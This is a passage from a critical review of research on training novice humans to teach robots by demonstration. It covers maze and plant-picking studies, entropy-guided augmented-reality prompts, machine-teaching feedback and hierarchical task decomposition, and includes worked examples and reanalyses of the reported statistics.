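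A simplified example with one dimension and no bin shows why the choice of demonstrations matters. The teacher has demonstrated on plants that lie, on average, 10 cm from the arm's starting position, and the robot now has to grasp a plant at 20 cm. The demonstrations suggest both "go 10 cm from the start" and "go to the plant." If v₁ is the variance of the demonstrated grasps relative to the start and v₂ their variance relative to the plant, the robot closes its hand at

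(10/v₁ + 20/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

Suppose the teacher's hand is accurate to about 1 cm. If every demonstration uses the same plant, both variances are 1, the two descriptions get equal weight, and the robot grasps at 15 cm, missing the plant by 5 cm. If the demonstrated plants are instead spread out with a standard deviation of 5 cm, v₁ is 26 and v₂ is still 1, so the robot grasps at 19.6 cm.

Sena and Howard study three kinds of failure, taken from an earlier survey of the field. One is undemonstrated states, the parts of the task that the teacher never showed and the robot still can't do. When this happens, the robot works in some places and fails in others, and the teacher has probably overestimated how far it can generalize.

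An ambiguous demonstration ("redundant" would be clearer) is so similar to earlier ones that it adds little or nothing. In the example, a tenth run to the same plant doesn't help the robot learn what the movement depends on. The skill doesn't get noticeably worse, but the teacher has wasted effort, probably because they underestimated what the robot had learned from the earlier runs.

A demonstration is incorrect if it fails to show the task, which may happen when a teacher struggles to steer the arm or forgets halfway which plant they meant to pick. Incorrect demonstrations leave efficacy unchanged or lower it, because this learner can't perform better than its demonstrations. If the teacher's hand goes to the neighboring plant, the grasps vary more relative to the target, and the robot gives less weight to the plant's position.

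### Guiding an arm through a maze

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a small robot arm to cross a flat, 20 by 30 cm maze with two obstacles. Participants held the end of the arm and moved it from a start zone, 20 cm wide and 6 cm deep, to a small round goal. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in the zone. Sena and Howard tested it from a grid of 140 points.

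Everyone taught the task three times, under different conditions. Without feedback, participants gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed. With visual feedback, they saw a picture of the maze after each demonstration, showing the path the robot would take from every test point, in green if it succeeded and red if it failed. The last condition kept this picture and added rules about where to demonstrate. Participants could start anywhere, but then had to give demonstrations within 4 cm of that start until green paths surrounded it. They then had to move toward the area with the most red, staying within 4 cm of a start that worked.

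To calculate efficiency, Sena and Howard counted only the demonstrations a person needed for the robot to succeed from 90% of the points. If the robot never reached 90%, they counted all of that person's demonstrations.

| Condition | Median efficiency | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 7.6% | |
| Visual feedback | 13.4% | p = 0.006 |
| Visual feedback and rules | 14% | p = 0.017 |

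Efficiency was 76% higher with visual feedback than without it, and 84% higher with both visual feedback and the rules. Sena and Howard describe this as an improvement of about 180%, but that figure is the efficiency with feedback as a percentage of the efficiency without it. Adding the rules to visual feedback made no significant difference (p = 0.801), although scores varied less with them. Nobody taught with the rules alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether rules would help people who can't see what the robot has learned.

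The picture had a more striking effect on efficacy. Every participant's robot came close to succeeding from all the points with it, while only seven of the 30 participants taught reasonably well without it. Unguided participants' main mistake was stopping too soon. At 13.4% efficiency, teaching the whole zone takes about seven demonstrations. Unguided participants gave fewer than that, so at 7.6% efficiency a typical one's robot could probably handle about half the zone at most.

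Without an optimal teaching set, nobody can calculate what share of the gap the picture closed. If the best possible teacher needed five demonstrations, the top efficiency would be 20%, and the picture would have closed 47% of the gap between the medians. If the teacher needed two, the picture would have closed 14%.

The design probably favored the picture, which showed people exactly the 140 paths that determined their score, so they could see which test cases the robot was still failing. Some of the gain could also have come from practice, because Sena and Howard describe the conditions as successive phases and don't mention varying their order.

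*Teaching Human Teachers to Teach Robot Learners* (Sena, Zhao and Howard, 2018) had already reported this experiment. Both papers report 30 participants and the same test result, F(2,58) = 7.952, so they are a single piece of evidence.

### Picking plants from a tray

For the second experiment, Sena and Howard recruited 36 people at a commercial plant grower. The participants knew how to sort plants but had no background in robotics. They taught a full-sized arm with a robotic hand to take a plant from a tray of 100 and drop it in a bin. For each demonstration, the participant pointed to a plant, guided the robot's hand to it and pressed a button to close the hand around it.

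Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so testing all 100 plants after every demonstration would have taken over 40 minutes each time. The teacher could see only a few attempts, and the experiment varied which ones. Nine people taught with each kind of feedback, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The group without feedback could watch the robot only after each session ended.

| Feedback after a demonstration | Average efficiency | Efficiency in the third session | Wrong plant demonstrated | Undemonstrated states | Ambiguous demonstrations |
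|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.4% | 4 | 499 | 54 |
| Robot repeats the plant just shown | 13.9% | 11.9% | 0 | 619 | 51 |
| Robot tries plants the teacher picks | 15.3% | 13.7% | 3 | 485 | 39 |
| Robot tries the four corners and the center | 23.5% | 27.0% | 3 | 827 | 6 |

Only the fixed test of the corners and center raised efficiency significantly. The paper's figure of 169% is again a ratio, averaged over comparisons with each of the three other groups, two of which also received feedback. Compared with just the group that received no feedback, the fixed test raised efficiency by 84%.

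The repeated attempt shows only that the robot can do what the teacher has just demonstrated. It seemed to help people notice mistakes, since nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant. The people who picked their own tests did little better than those without feedback. They could have asked for the corners and the center, but choosing a revealing test requires suspecting where the robot will fail, which is the same judgment needed to choose a good demonstration.

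The group that practiced without feedback did not improve, averaging 13.5% in its first two sessions and 11.4% in its third, which makes it less likely that practice explains the gains in the maze. In the first session, the group that saw the fixed test was not significantly more efficient than the groups that saw repeated or self-chosen attempts, but in the third it was ahead of every other group.

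The number of undemonstrated states makes this success look doubtful. Each group taught 27 sessions, which gave it 2,700 chances to leave a plant out. If the published totals count the plants still missing at the end of each session, the group with the fixed test left out 31% and the group without feedback 18%. The most efficient teachers, those with the fixed test, would then have produced robots that could handle roughly 70% of the tray, compared with roughly 80% for the robots taught without feedback. Dividing these shares by the efficiencies suggests that people gave about three demonstrations with the fixed test and about six without feedback. These figures are rough because they combine averages, but they match the pattern of teachers A and C in the invented example.

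Sena and Howard give two possible reasons for the missing plants. People may have thought the robot had seen enough, or they may have run out of time, because the robot's five attempts after each demonstration took about two minutes. But 15 minutes should have been enough for about five demonstrations, so many people probably stopped before they had to. A teacher who saw the robot succeed at all four corners and in the center would have had good reason to think it could manage the plants in between.

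Sena and Howard take the small number of ambiguous demonstrations as a sign of better teaching. That is partly right, but people who give three demonstrations also have fewer chances to repeat themselves than people who give six. Comparing the groups after the same number of demonstrations would have separated the two effects, and Sena and Howard had the data to do this because they recalculated the robot's performance after every demonstration.

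Testing the robot takes time, which is itself a problem. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) argues for giving people feedback while they teach, so that they don't have to stop and test.

### Where the gaps were

Sena and Howard count the situations that people left out but don't map them. Their illustrations of typical failures show one set of demonstrations that leaves part of the tray uncovered and another with several demonstrations bunched at the top. This is evidence that people cluster their demonstrations and leave areas empty, but not that they tend to avoid any particular place, such as the corners or the far edge.

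The explanation that people misjudge the robot comes from the model, and neither experiment reports a measure of what participants believed the robot could do. Participants' behavior fits the explanation fairly well, though. In the maze, they stopped earlier when they couldn't see the red paths, and at the tray, seeing the robot repeat a demonstration didn't help them. But unguided teachers may also have stopped early because they were bored with moving the arm or reluctant to hold up the experiment.

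### Decision points and coverage

On Cakmak and Lopes's maps, a demonstration from one well-chosen starting point could teach almost the whole task, because the learner had to learn only a few feature weights, and a weight learned in one part of the map applies everywhere.

The robot arm's learner reproduces movements, adapting them to the new positions of the plant and the bin, rather than inferring a reward and planning. The adaptation becomes less reliable as the new positions get further from the demonstrated ones. A demonstration therefore helps mainly with nearby positions, and a good teaching set has to be spread over the workspace. The advice in the two studies differs accordingly. Cakmak and Lopes told people to demonstrate at decision points, while the maze rules were to work outward from what the robot could already do.

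Advice for teaching one kind of learner could do harm with the other. Suppose the routes to the left and right of an obstacle are about equally good. For a learner that infers rewards, this decision point is an excellent place to start. A learner that averages movements may combine a run past the left side with one past the right and steer into the obstacle, so the teacher should always pass on the same side.

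Spreading demonstrations out also rules out wrong explanations, so the difference isn't absolute. In the one-dimensional example, runs to different plants show that the grasp depends on the plant rather than the distance from the start, much as a run from a decision point rules out wrong weights. Two well-separated plants might be enough to show this if the arm moved equally well everywhere. But its joints have to bend differently to reach each part of the tray, so a few extreme plants may not be enough.

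Gaps in coverage are easier to find than decision points, because a program can identify where the robot's uncertainty is high without knowing the teacher's preferences. *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstration* uses a measure of this uncertainty to suggest where novices should give their next demonstration.

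## Suggesting the next demonstration to novices with augmented reality

Sena and Howard's maze participants saw a picture of every start from which the robot still failed, and chose for themselves where to demonstrate next. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (Sakr, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a program made that choice and showed it to the teacher through an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the real scene. Participants practiced with the headset for three guided lessons, then had to choose their demonstrations without it.

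### Scoring every starting point

The task was a larger version of the maze. A robot arm had to draw a line on a whiteboard from a start zone, 45 cm wide and 15 cm deep, to a goal, without touching an obstacle or leaving the marked area. Participants steered the arm with a joystick, and the learner was the same kind that Sena and Howard used. The program chose each new demonstration as follows:

1. Cover the start zone with a grid of 56 points, 4 by 14.
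2. Train the robot on the demonstrations so far.
3. Work out the path the robot would now take from each point.
4. Score how badly each path fails and convert the score to an entropy.
5. Ask for a demonstration from the point with the highest entropy, and go back to step 2 until the robot succeeds from at least 90% of the points.

The score and the entropy are

p = w₁ · d_goal + w₂ · n_collision + w₃ · n_outside

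H = −Σ p log p.

Here d_goal is the distance between the end of the path and the goal, n_collision is the number of sampled positions on the path that lie inside an obstacle, and n_outside is the number outside the marked area. The program divides each by its largest value before adding them. Sakr and colleagues set the weights w by experiment.

In an invented example with five starts, all three weights are 1/3, the largest values are 10 cm, 20 positions and 10 positions, and each start contributes one term to the sum:

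| Start | Distance from goal | Positions in an obstacle | Positions outside | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| C | 5 cm | 4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| D | 4 cm | 10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| E | 10 cm | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The next demonstration should start at D. Another run from A would be redundant because the robot already succeeds there. A run from D corrects a failure, and it probably also helps at nearby positions, because this learner adapts a movement to them.

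The formula gives E the same score as A, even though the robot fails at E in every possible way, because −p ln p rises only until p reaches about 0.37 and then falls back to zero. Smaller weights avoid this. If each were 0.12, p could never exceed 0.36 and E would score highest. The rule would then choose wherever the robot does worst, with or without the logarithm. Despite the name, p is a penalty, not a probability, so the method measures failure rather than the learner's uncertainty.

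It also works only if the program is given the goal, the obstacles and the boundary in advance. In the 2012 navigation tasks, the learner had to learn what counts as a good path, so it would not have had such a score.

### Why the worst spot can be a poor choice

A demonstration from the spot where the robot does worst isn't necessarily the one that helps most, and a series of them may not form the smallest teaching set. Suppose ten starts lie in a row, and each demonstration teaches the robot to succeed from its own start and the two on either side. Demonstrations from starts 3 and 8 cover the whole row. But if the robot does worse the farther it is from a demonstrated start, a teacher who always demonstrates next from the worst spot can't cover the row with two demonstrations, whichever start comes first. A teacher who begins at 3 must go to 10 next, which leaves 6 and 7 uncovered and requires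 a third demonstration. A teacher who begins at 4 needs four.

The entropy rule uses up demonstrations at the edges, where half of their reach falls outside the zone. It considers only the robot's current performance, while Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm, which is also greedy, chooses each demonstration by calculating how much uncertainty each candidate would leave. The row exaggerates the entropy rule's weakness, though, because this learner also benefits from variety. Widely spaced starts help it identify which reference points matter, so corners may be more useful than their immediate surroundings suggest.

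### Comparison with the 4 cm rules

Before recruiting participants, Sakr and colleagues compared their rule with Sena and Howard's, under which the teacher keeps new starting points within 4 cm of earlier ones until the robot succeeds all around them. They simulated a lesson from each of the 56 possible first points under both rules, once with paths from a motion-planning program and once with paths one of the researchers had demonstrated.

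Sakr and colleagues report that the entropy rule improved efficiency, the success rate divided by the number of demonstrations, by 210%. Sena and Howard's rules broke down when the teacher had used up all the neighboring points and the robot still performed poorly, which happened in 61% of the trials. This may be partly because Sena and Howard set the 4 cm step for a zone of 20 by 6 cm, and the new zone has more than five times the area. If Sakr and colleagues kept the step at 4 cm, as their description suggests, a teacher could hardly get beyond the next grid point.

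The entropy rule was also less sensitive to the quality of the paths. With the researcher's paths instead of the planner's, its efficiency fell by 33.9%, while that of the older rules fell by a reported 200%. Efficiency cannot fall by more than 100%, so the 200% is probably the difference as a percentage of the lower value.

### Three guided lessons

The user study had 24 participants, with an average age of 24, in two groups of 12. Each person first gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed, then saw in the headset which starting points had worked. In the three guided lessons that followed, one group saw a heatmap of entropy across the whole zone, and the other saw only the point with the highest entropy. Everyone then taught the maze again without guidance. In a final unguided test, they taught the reverse task, in which the robot started from one fixed point and had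 to reach any of 32 points in a goal zone.

| | Heatmap group | Single-point group |
|---|---|---|
| Median demonstrations before training | 6 | 7 |
| Median after training, same maze | 4 | 4 |
| Median after training, reversed maze | 4 | 4 |
| Reported gain in efficiency, same maze | 140% | 164% |
| Reported gain in efficiency, reversed maze | 146% | 198% |

The robots' success rates were similar before and after training, so people taught about as much with fewer demonstrations. Going from a median of six demonstrations to four should then raise efficiency by about 50%, and going from seven to four by about 75%. The published gains are much larger. They fit the medians better if 140% means 140% of the earlier efficiency, a rise of 40%, which is how Sena and Howard reported their own improvements. This reading is likely but not certain, because two people began with 18 and 23 demonstrations,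 which could make the averages differ from the medians.

The smallest teaching set is unknown here as well, but one participant taught the robot the whole zone with three good demonstrations. If the minimum is three, training removed 67% of the surplus demonstrations in the heatmap group and 75% in the single-point group. If the minimum is two, it removed 50% and 60%, respectively.

The evidence that efficiency rose is strong, with the data about 1,400 times as likely if training had an effect as if it had none. But the study had no untrained group, so it can't separate the effect of the entropy display from the effects of practice or of seeing the successes and failures after the first lesson. Sena and Howard's plant sorters did not improve with practice alone, which makes practice an unlikely explanation, but there is no similar evidence against the feedback. The comparison of the two displays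 was inconclusive.

In Sakr and colleagues' study, 19 of the 24 novices laid out a grid of points and gave more demonstrations than the robot needed, whereas participants in Sena and Howard's earlier maze study stopped too soon. The tasks and learners were nearly the same in both studies, so it would be unsafe to claim that novices generally teach too little or too much.

### Corners or coverage

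Participants had no markers to follow in the final tests, so they must have learned something from the guided lessons. They could have learned the principle of demonstrating where the robot is weakest, or just a set of steps to follow.

Much of the evidence is consistent with participants having memorized a recipe. Trained participants moved their demonstrations from the interior of the zone to its corners, and one explained that few points were needed "as long as I pick the four corners of the rectangular area." Almost all gave about as many demonstrations in the repeat test as they had averaged in the guided lessons. They gave a median of four again in the reversed maze, though its zone had 32 points instead of 56. Both zones were rectangles, so someone who had memorized "four corners" would have done as well as someone who understood why corners help.

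Some people seem to have understood more. Several in the heatmap group said it helped to see how far the effect of each demonstration spread, and some counted the points that one demonstration had covered and spaced their later ones accordingly. That method would work for a zone of any shape. A test in which corners are a bad choice, such as a zone divided by a wall, would distinguish between the two explanations, but Sakr and colleagues did not run one.

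Without the display, some people still couldn't tell what the robot knew, and they didn't trust what they had learned. Eight of the 24 rated their own performance lower after training, and one who had cut back from 16 demonstrations to four was "not sure I covered 90%."

### Explaining how the robot learns

A lighter form of help would be to explain once how the robot learns and let the teacher choose the demonstrations. Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023) proposed a study of this in *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*. Participants would guide a robot arm by hand to put one object in a target position and another on a slide. One group would get general instructions, and the other would also learn how the robot uses demonstrations and how they affect its later behavior. They planned to compare the quality of the teaching and to measure mental and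 physical effort with questionnaires, pupil size and motion tracking.

The paper proposes a study and has no results. Cakmak and Thomaz expected that such explanations would take too long and that most people would still struggle to find the best examples. The planned comparison would test that expectation.

### When the robot asks and the teacher has to guess why

Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, tested what people learn from a robot's requests alone. In the study, 26 people used a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. They gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose, then ten from positions the robot requested. For one group, the robot based its requests on its own uncertainty. For the other, the requests went from easy to hard, starting close to the goal and gradually moving farther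 away. Afterward, everyone gave ten more demonstrations of the same task and ten of a new task with an extra obstacle, again choosing the starting positions themselves.

Only one person in 13 (7.7%) in the uncertainty group worked out that the robot was asking for help where it lacked confidence. In the easy-to-hard group, 61.5% recognized the pattern. When they chose for themselves again, 53.8% of the easy-to-hard group said they used it, compared with 38.5% of the uncertainty group. The easy-to-hard requests also took less than half as much of the teachers' time and led to a median of 5 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the uncertainty group.

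The robots' results look just as one-sided. After guidance, the median success rate was 90% in the easy-to-hard group and 0% in the uncertainty group. On the new task, the medians were 45% and 0%. But these figures don't measure teaching alone, because each group's demonstrations trained a different learning algorithm. With an expert's demonstrations on the first task, the easy-to-hard algorithm reached 100% and the uncertainty group's algorithm only about 40%. Someone in the uncertainty group could have chosen much better starts and still seen no success. The answers about strategy are better evidence, and they suggest that people learn little from uncertainty-based requests if they can't see the uncertainty. Sakr and colleagues' participants could at least see the requests settle into a simple pattern on a rectangle.

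### Guidance for large-scale data collection

Developers of general-purpose robots need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, which people often record without a robot, using a handheld gripper with a camera. *EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adds a headset that shows three scores from 0 to 100 before each recording, for the novelty of the gripper camera's view, the view from the head, and the hand's position. A program computes the scores by comparing the current views and position with the most similar earlier recordings. The person can then move the objects or start from a different position. Because the scores measure novelty rather than failure, they require neither a trained robot nor a definition of success.

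Xu and colleagues trained the same model on guided and unguided recordings and tested each version 20 times per task:

| Task | Demonstrations | Success, unguided | Success, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a box | 200 | 40% | 65% |
| | 400 | 70% | 100% |
| Sort two peppers into trays | 200 | 10% | 50% |
| | 400 | 50% | 75% |
| Store garlic in a drawer | 200 | 0% | 15% |
| | 400 | 0% | 50% |

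Guidance added an average of 4.3 seconds per recording. For the peppers, 200 guided demonstrations did as well as 400 unguided ones. The scores may not explain all of the improvement. Guided collectors could also start recording in the middle of a task, which gave the robot more practice with the later steps, and the measured variety of the camera images rose by only 3% to 5%. Xu and colleagues don't say how many people collected the data, so differences in skill between collectors could also explain some of the improvement.

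*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a phone to draw the path the current model would take through the real scene. When the path looks wrong, the user records a correction, and the model updates within minutes. In tests on four tasks, this took half as many demonstrations as adding ordinary recordings in the best case. In a block-sorting test, 50 corrections made this way worked about as well as 50 made while a real robot was running (scores of 0.91 and 0.88) and took 56 seconds each instead of 92. Users needed 39 seconds per useful correction when they could ask for a new prediction at any moment and look for weak spots themselves, compared with 76 when they began from random positions and followed the predicted path until it went wrong.

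## Training novices by showing them the optimal action

Displays like those of Sakr and colleagues show teachers where the robot needs help, but not how to perform the movement there. Matthew Howard, who co-wrote the maze and plant-tray studies, and colleagues at King's College London have used machine teaching to train people in each skill in separate experiments. A program computes the best demonstrations for a practice task whose answer it already has, and novices see how their own demonstrations compare. The researchers hope that people will then teach better on tasks for which no program has the answer.

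### The two-level problem

A demonstration in these experiments is a single state and the action to take there, not a whole run. The teacher has a fixed number of them, N, and has to solve

minimize ‖θ̃ − θ‖ over all teaching sets D, subject to θ̃ = learner(D) and size of D ≤ N.

Here θ is the list of numbers that defines the target skill, θ̃ is the list the robot learns, and the bars denote the distance between them. The problem has two levels because the teacher's problem contains the learner's problem of fitting θ̃ to the data. The teacher can change θ̃ only by changing the data.

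The learner assumes that the right action is a weighted sum of features of the state, and it finds the weights by ridge regression. Let Φ be a table with one row for each demonstrated state and one column for each feature, and let u be the list of actions the teacher shows. The learner computes

θ̃ = Mu, where M = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ.

The small constant λ pulls the estimates toward zero. M depends on the states but not on the actions. Now let ū be the actions that would lead the learner exactly to the target, so that θ = Mū. Subtracting gives θ̃ − θ = M(u − ū), and therefore

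‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ ‖M‖ · ‖u − ū‖.

The first factor, ‖M‖, is the most that M can stretch any list of numbers, and the states determine it. The second factor is the distance between the teacher's actions and the optimal ones.

An invented example in one dimension shows the two factors at work. A robot on a rail should cover a fifth of the remaining distance to position 23 at each step, so its move from position r is 4.6 − 0.2r. It has two numbers to learn, the −0.2 and the 4.6, and needs two demonstrations. Suppose the teacher makes a single mistake, showing a move from position 10 that is one unit too long, and gets the other demonstration exactly right:

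| Demonstrated positions | Robot comes to rest at | Error in the learned numbers | Limit set by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 24.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 and 12 | 15.1 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

The mistake is the same in both rows, but it does four times as much damage when the two positions are close together, because the robot has to estimate the trend from a short stretch of rail.

### A score for the choice of states

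Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, studied the first factor. Their robot was a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot, and the learner had to find two weights, one for the pendulum's angle and one for its speed. Participants used sliders to pick two states, each a combination of angle and speed, and the program supplied the correct motor force for each, plus a little random noise.

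If each state's feature vector has length one, the expected squared error in the weights is close to 2σ²/sin²ω, where σ is the size of the noise and ω is the angle between the two vectors. The error is smallest when the vectors are at right angles, so the best pair has one state in which the pendulum is horizontal and at rest, and another in which it is vertical and moving fast. Aoyama and Howard scored each pair out of 100 by multiplying the absolute value of the determinant of Φ, which here equals sin ω, by 100. A pair that scores 50 has four times the expected squared error of a pair that scores 100.

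The 32 participants taught two skills, swinging without slowing down and moving quickly to a position without overshooting. In one session on the first skill, the trained group saw the score. They could change their two states and check the score as often as they liked before submitting. The control group taught the same sessions without seeing the score.

With the score on the screen, the trained group's demonstration scores rose by 39 points on average, while the control group's fell by 4 (p = 0.009). The robot's movements improved too, but the difference between the groups was just short of significance (p = 0.062). The abstract gives a reduction in error of up to 66.5%, but this figure is not in the results, so it is better read as a best case than as a typical gain.

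The gain on the first skill largely disappeared once the score was no longer shown, leaving the trained group's demonstrations only 3 points better than at the start. On the second skill, for which nobody had seen a score, the trained group's demonstrations were 35 points better than before, compared with a change of −1 point in the control group (p = 0.029).

Aoyama and Howard conclude that one guided session can improve teaching across skills. But it is odd that the improvement carried over to another skill without being retained. The score depends only on the states, so the best pair is the same for both skills, and anyone who understood or simply remembered a good pair could have used it for both. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so chance may account for part of the difference. The lack of retention is easier to explain, because a person can raise the score by moving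 the sliders until the number goes up, without learning why one pair is better than another.

### Arrows for the right action

Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) addressed the second factor in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*. (This Zhu is not the co-author of the 2018 overview of machine teaching.) In their study, the program picked the states and the participants supplied the actions, the reverse of the pendulum study.

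In the first of two experiments, 32 people taught a simulated two-link arm by drawing arrows on a screen to show the direction and strength of the force to apply to its tip. In the second, 32 new people taught a small real arm, and each arrow showed the tip's next movement. None of the participants had a professional background in robotics. The learner had five features in the simulation and three on the real arm. Because it needs at least as many states as features, lessons were limited to five and three demonstrations, respectively.

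Each experiment had five phases:

1. Teach the robot to reach a target point, without guidance.
2. Teach it to reach a target line, without guidance.
3. Teach the target point eight more times. Trained participants saw the optimal arrow next to their own after each demonstration, and untrained participants did not.
4. Repeat phase 1.
5. Repeat phase 2.

The states differed from phase to phase, so participants couldn't memorize arrows and reproduce them. After each phase, everyone watched the robot perform what it had learned.

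Zhu and colleagues measured teaching by the error ‖θ̃ − θ‖ on the left of the bound. The table shows the average change in this error from the first attempt at the same skill, so negative numbers are improvements. The numbers in parentheses are presumably standard deviations.

| | Trained | Untrained | Fall in the trained group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, last guided lesson | −2.03 (0.82) | 0.025 (0.53) | 69% |
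| Simulated arm, same skill, arrows gone | −1.51 (0.84) | −0.22 (0.56) | 51% |
| Simulated arm, untrained skill | −1.47 (0.80) | −0.06 (0.64) | 50% |
| Real arm, last guided lesson | −5.30 (1.79) | −1.54 (3.44) | 88% |
| Real arm, same skill, arrows gone | −4.55 (1.80) | −0.35 (2.46) | 76% |
| Real arm, untrained skill | −6.32 (2.92) | 2.21 (5.54) | 77% |

I calculated the 76% from the other figures. The paper prints the 4.55 beside it without a minus sign but describes it as an improvement.

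The abstract reports that training improved teaching by 78.83% on the trained skill and 63.69% on the new one, averaged over the two experiments. The 78.83% comes from the last guided lesson, when participants were still getting corrections. Without the arrows, the average improvement on the trained skill was about 64%, which is a fairer measure of what people had learned.

An optimal teacher would have zero error in this setup, so the percentage fall in error is also the share of the gap to optimal teaching that training closed. Training closed 51% of the gap on the simulated arm and 76% on the real one, or about 44% and 70% after subtracting the small changes in the untrained groups. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups were equal in size, the trained group's lead on the simulated arm after the arrows were removed is about five times its standard error.

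The untrained group also shows the effect of practice alone, which Sakr and colleagues' study did not test. These teachers gave eight extra lessons and watched the robot perform, but on the simulated arm they did not improve. Seeing the robot's failures helped people a great deal in Sena and Howard's maze, but there the failures showed them where to demonstrate next. A replay of a robot missing its target doesn't show which of several arrows was wrong or by how much.

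### What people learned from the arrows

At first, people in both groups tended to draw long arrows that pointed at the target. Most of the untrained group then varied only the direction. Zhu and colleagues report that the trained group came to consider both direction and length.

The published parameters show why length was the harder part. On the real arm, the optimal movement covers only a fifth of the remaining distance, as in the example on the rail. People would naturally draw an arrow that reaches the target to mean "go there," but that arrow is five times too long. The task doesn't specify how fast the robot should approach, so untrained participants could hardly have known the right length. The arrows showing the optimal action gave them this information as well as training.

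This also affects the transfer test. By my calculation, the target line and the target point on the real arm both call for moving a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. On the simulated arm, the strength of the pull and the damping are also the same for both skills. A participant who had learned only "draw it much shorter" would therefore have done better on the new skill too. The results show that people can carry a correction over from a point to a line, but testing whether they had become better teachers in general would have required a second skill with a different speed. Sakr and colleagues' reversed maze had a similar weakness, because the corners worked there as well.

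The error measure also doesn't track whether the robot reaches the target. For example, a hypothetical teacher on the real arm who always draws an arrow covering half the remaining distance teaches the robot to approach the target quickly and stop there, but has an error of about 7.7, worse than the untrained participants' average of roughly 6. Another hypothetical teacher, who teaches the robot to make the same small movement wherever it is, has an error of only 0.28, even though the robot passes the target and never stops. This error is low because the measure adds up differences in numbers of very different sizes, and this teacher gets the large ones right. Real participants' errors were less clear-cut, and in the sample paths that Zhu and colleagues publish, one untrained participant's robot did stay well away from the target. But the percentages in the table describe how closely the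 robot copied a particular controller, and some of the error that training removed may have been harmless.

The experiments also don't show how long the improvement lasts. Zhu and colleagues write that people retained their ability over time, but they mention no delay between the last guided lesson and phase 4. On the simulated arm, people had already lost some of the gain by phase 4. Their error had fallen by 69% with the arrows, but by 51% without them.

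### The untested half

Zhu and colleagues chose the states almost at random, using a program that added them one at a time and rejected any that would make Φ badly conditioned, as in the second row of the rail example. They did not let participants choose the states because Sena and Howard had found that people struggle to pick states that test how well a robot generalizes, and because many different sets of states are equally good for this learner, which might confuse a beginner.

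The arrow training improved the actions people showed but did not test their choice of situations. Isolating one skill was sensible for a first training study. Cakmak and Lopes's participants had the opposite task, choosing only the starting situations. Participants in the arrow experiments could not have made the same mistakes, and the results don't suggest that arrow training would correct them.

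Machine teaching's contribution was limited because, with λ close to zero, the optimal arrow is simply what the target controller would do in that state. The theory supplied the number of demonstrations and the assurance that better arrows would mean a better robot, but novices learned in the ordinary way, by trying, seeing the right answer and trying again. The pendulum score used more of the theory but produced less lasting improvement, perhaps partly because a score only rates a choice, while an arrow shows the right one. No one has yet shown novices the best states in the same way, next to their own choices.

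Sun and colleagues trained people to assign rewards and kept the same division. They also gave ten new people the 2024 arrow training, but only to compare the robots those people taught with robots taught by reward.

Hou and colleagues come closer to testing whether guidance teaches people to choose good starting positions, because their participants chose the positions themselves both before and after the robot guided them. The two groups taught different algorithms, but comparing each person's robots before and after guidance avoids that problem. After easy-to-hard guidance, the median rise in the robot's success rate was 15 percentage points, and half the participants gained between 0 and 45. After uncertainty-based guidance, the median rise was zero. But the study had no group without guidance, so practice with an awkward joystick might have produced some of the gain. Also, 18 of the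 26 participants had some or extensive experience with machine learning, so they were not typical novices.

### Practice across several household tasks

Longer jobs raise a different problem of choice, which is where to cut the job into pieces that the robot can reuse. Researchers led from the Georgia Institute of Technology have studied whether people can learn this. Moorman, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*, use the example of a robot that mixes soil for plants and needs one scoop of sand and one of manure. A teacher can demonstrate this in three ways:

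- As one long movement. The robot can then make that mixture again, or multiples of it, and nothing else.
- As one piece for scooping and pouring sand and another for manure. The robot can now make any mixture of the two, but if somebody moves the sand bucket, it will scoop at the old spot and pour out nothing.
- With scooping and pouring as separate pieces. The robot can make any mixture and cope with a bucket that has moved.

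In Moorman and colleagues' first experiment, only 10 of 28 people used any reusable pieces without prompting. In a second experiment with 24 people, three kinds of help did not get everyone to choose the right pieces: written instructions for a similar task, an expert's demonstration of a similar task, and a demonstration of what had gone wrong in the current task. Everyone succeeded only after watching a video of an expert teaching the same task they were about to teach. But an expert who has to record a video for each new task could teach the robot directly instead.

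The third experiment tested whether practice across tasks could replace the video. Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had published it earlier as *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction*, so the two papers describe the same 28 participants. After an introductory video about making an omelet and a practice round, each person taught a robot arm four sets of tasks (packing a box, setting a table, mixing soil and dispensing medicine) by moving the arm by hand. They taught each set unaided, then watched an expert's video of the best way to divide it up. By the fourth set, they had seen expert solutions for the other three sets but not for the one they were about to teach. Seven people followed each of four task orders, so that differences in difficulty between tasks would not distort the comparison.

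Three coders scored how well people divided up the tasks. The scores rose with experience (p < 0.001), and the significant improvement was between the first set and each later one. Teaching time fell. The number of redundant pieces, which do something the robot could already do with other pieces, declined overall (p = 0.046), though no two rounds differed significantly.

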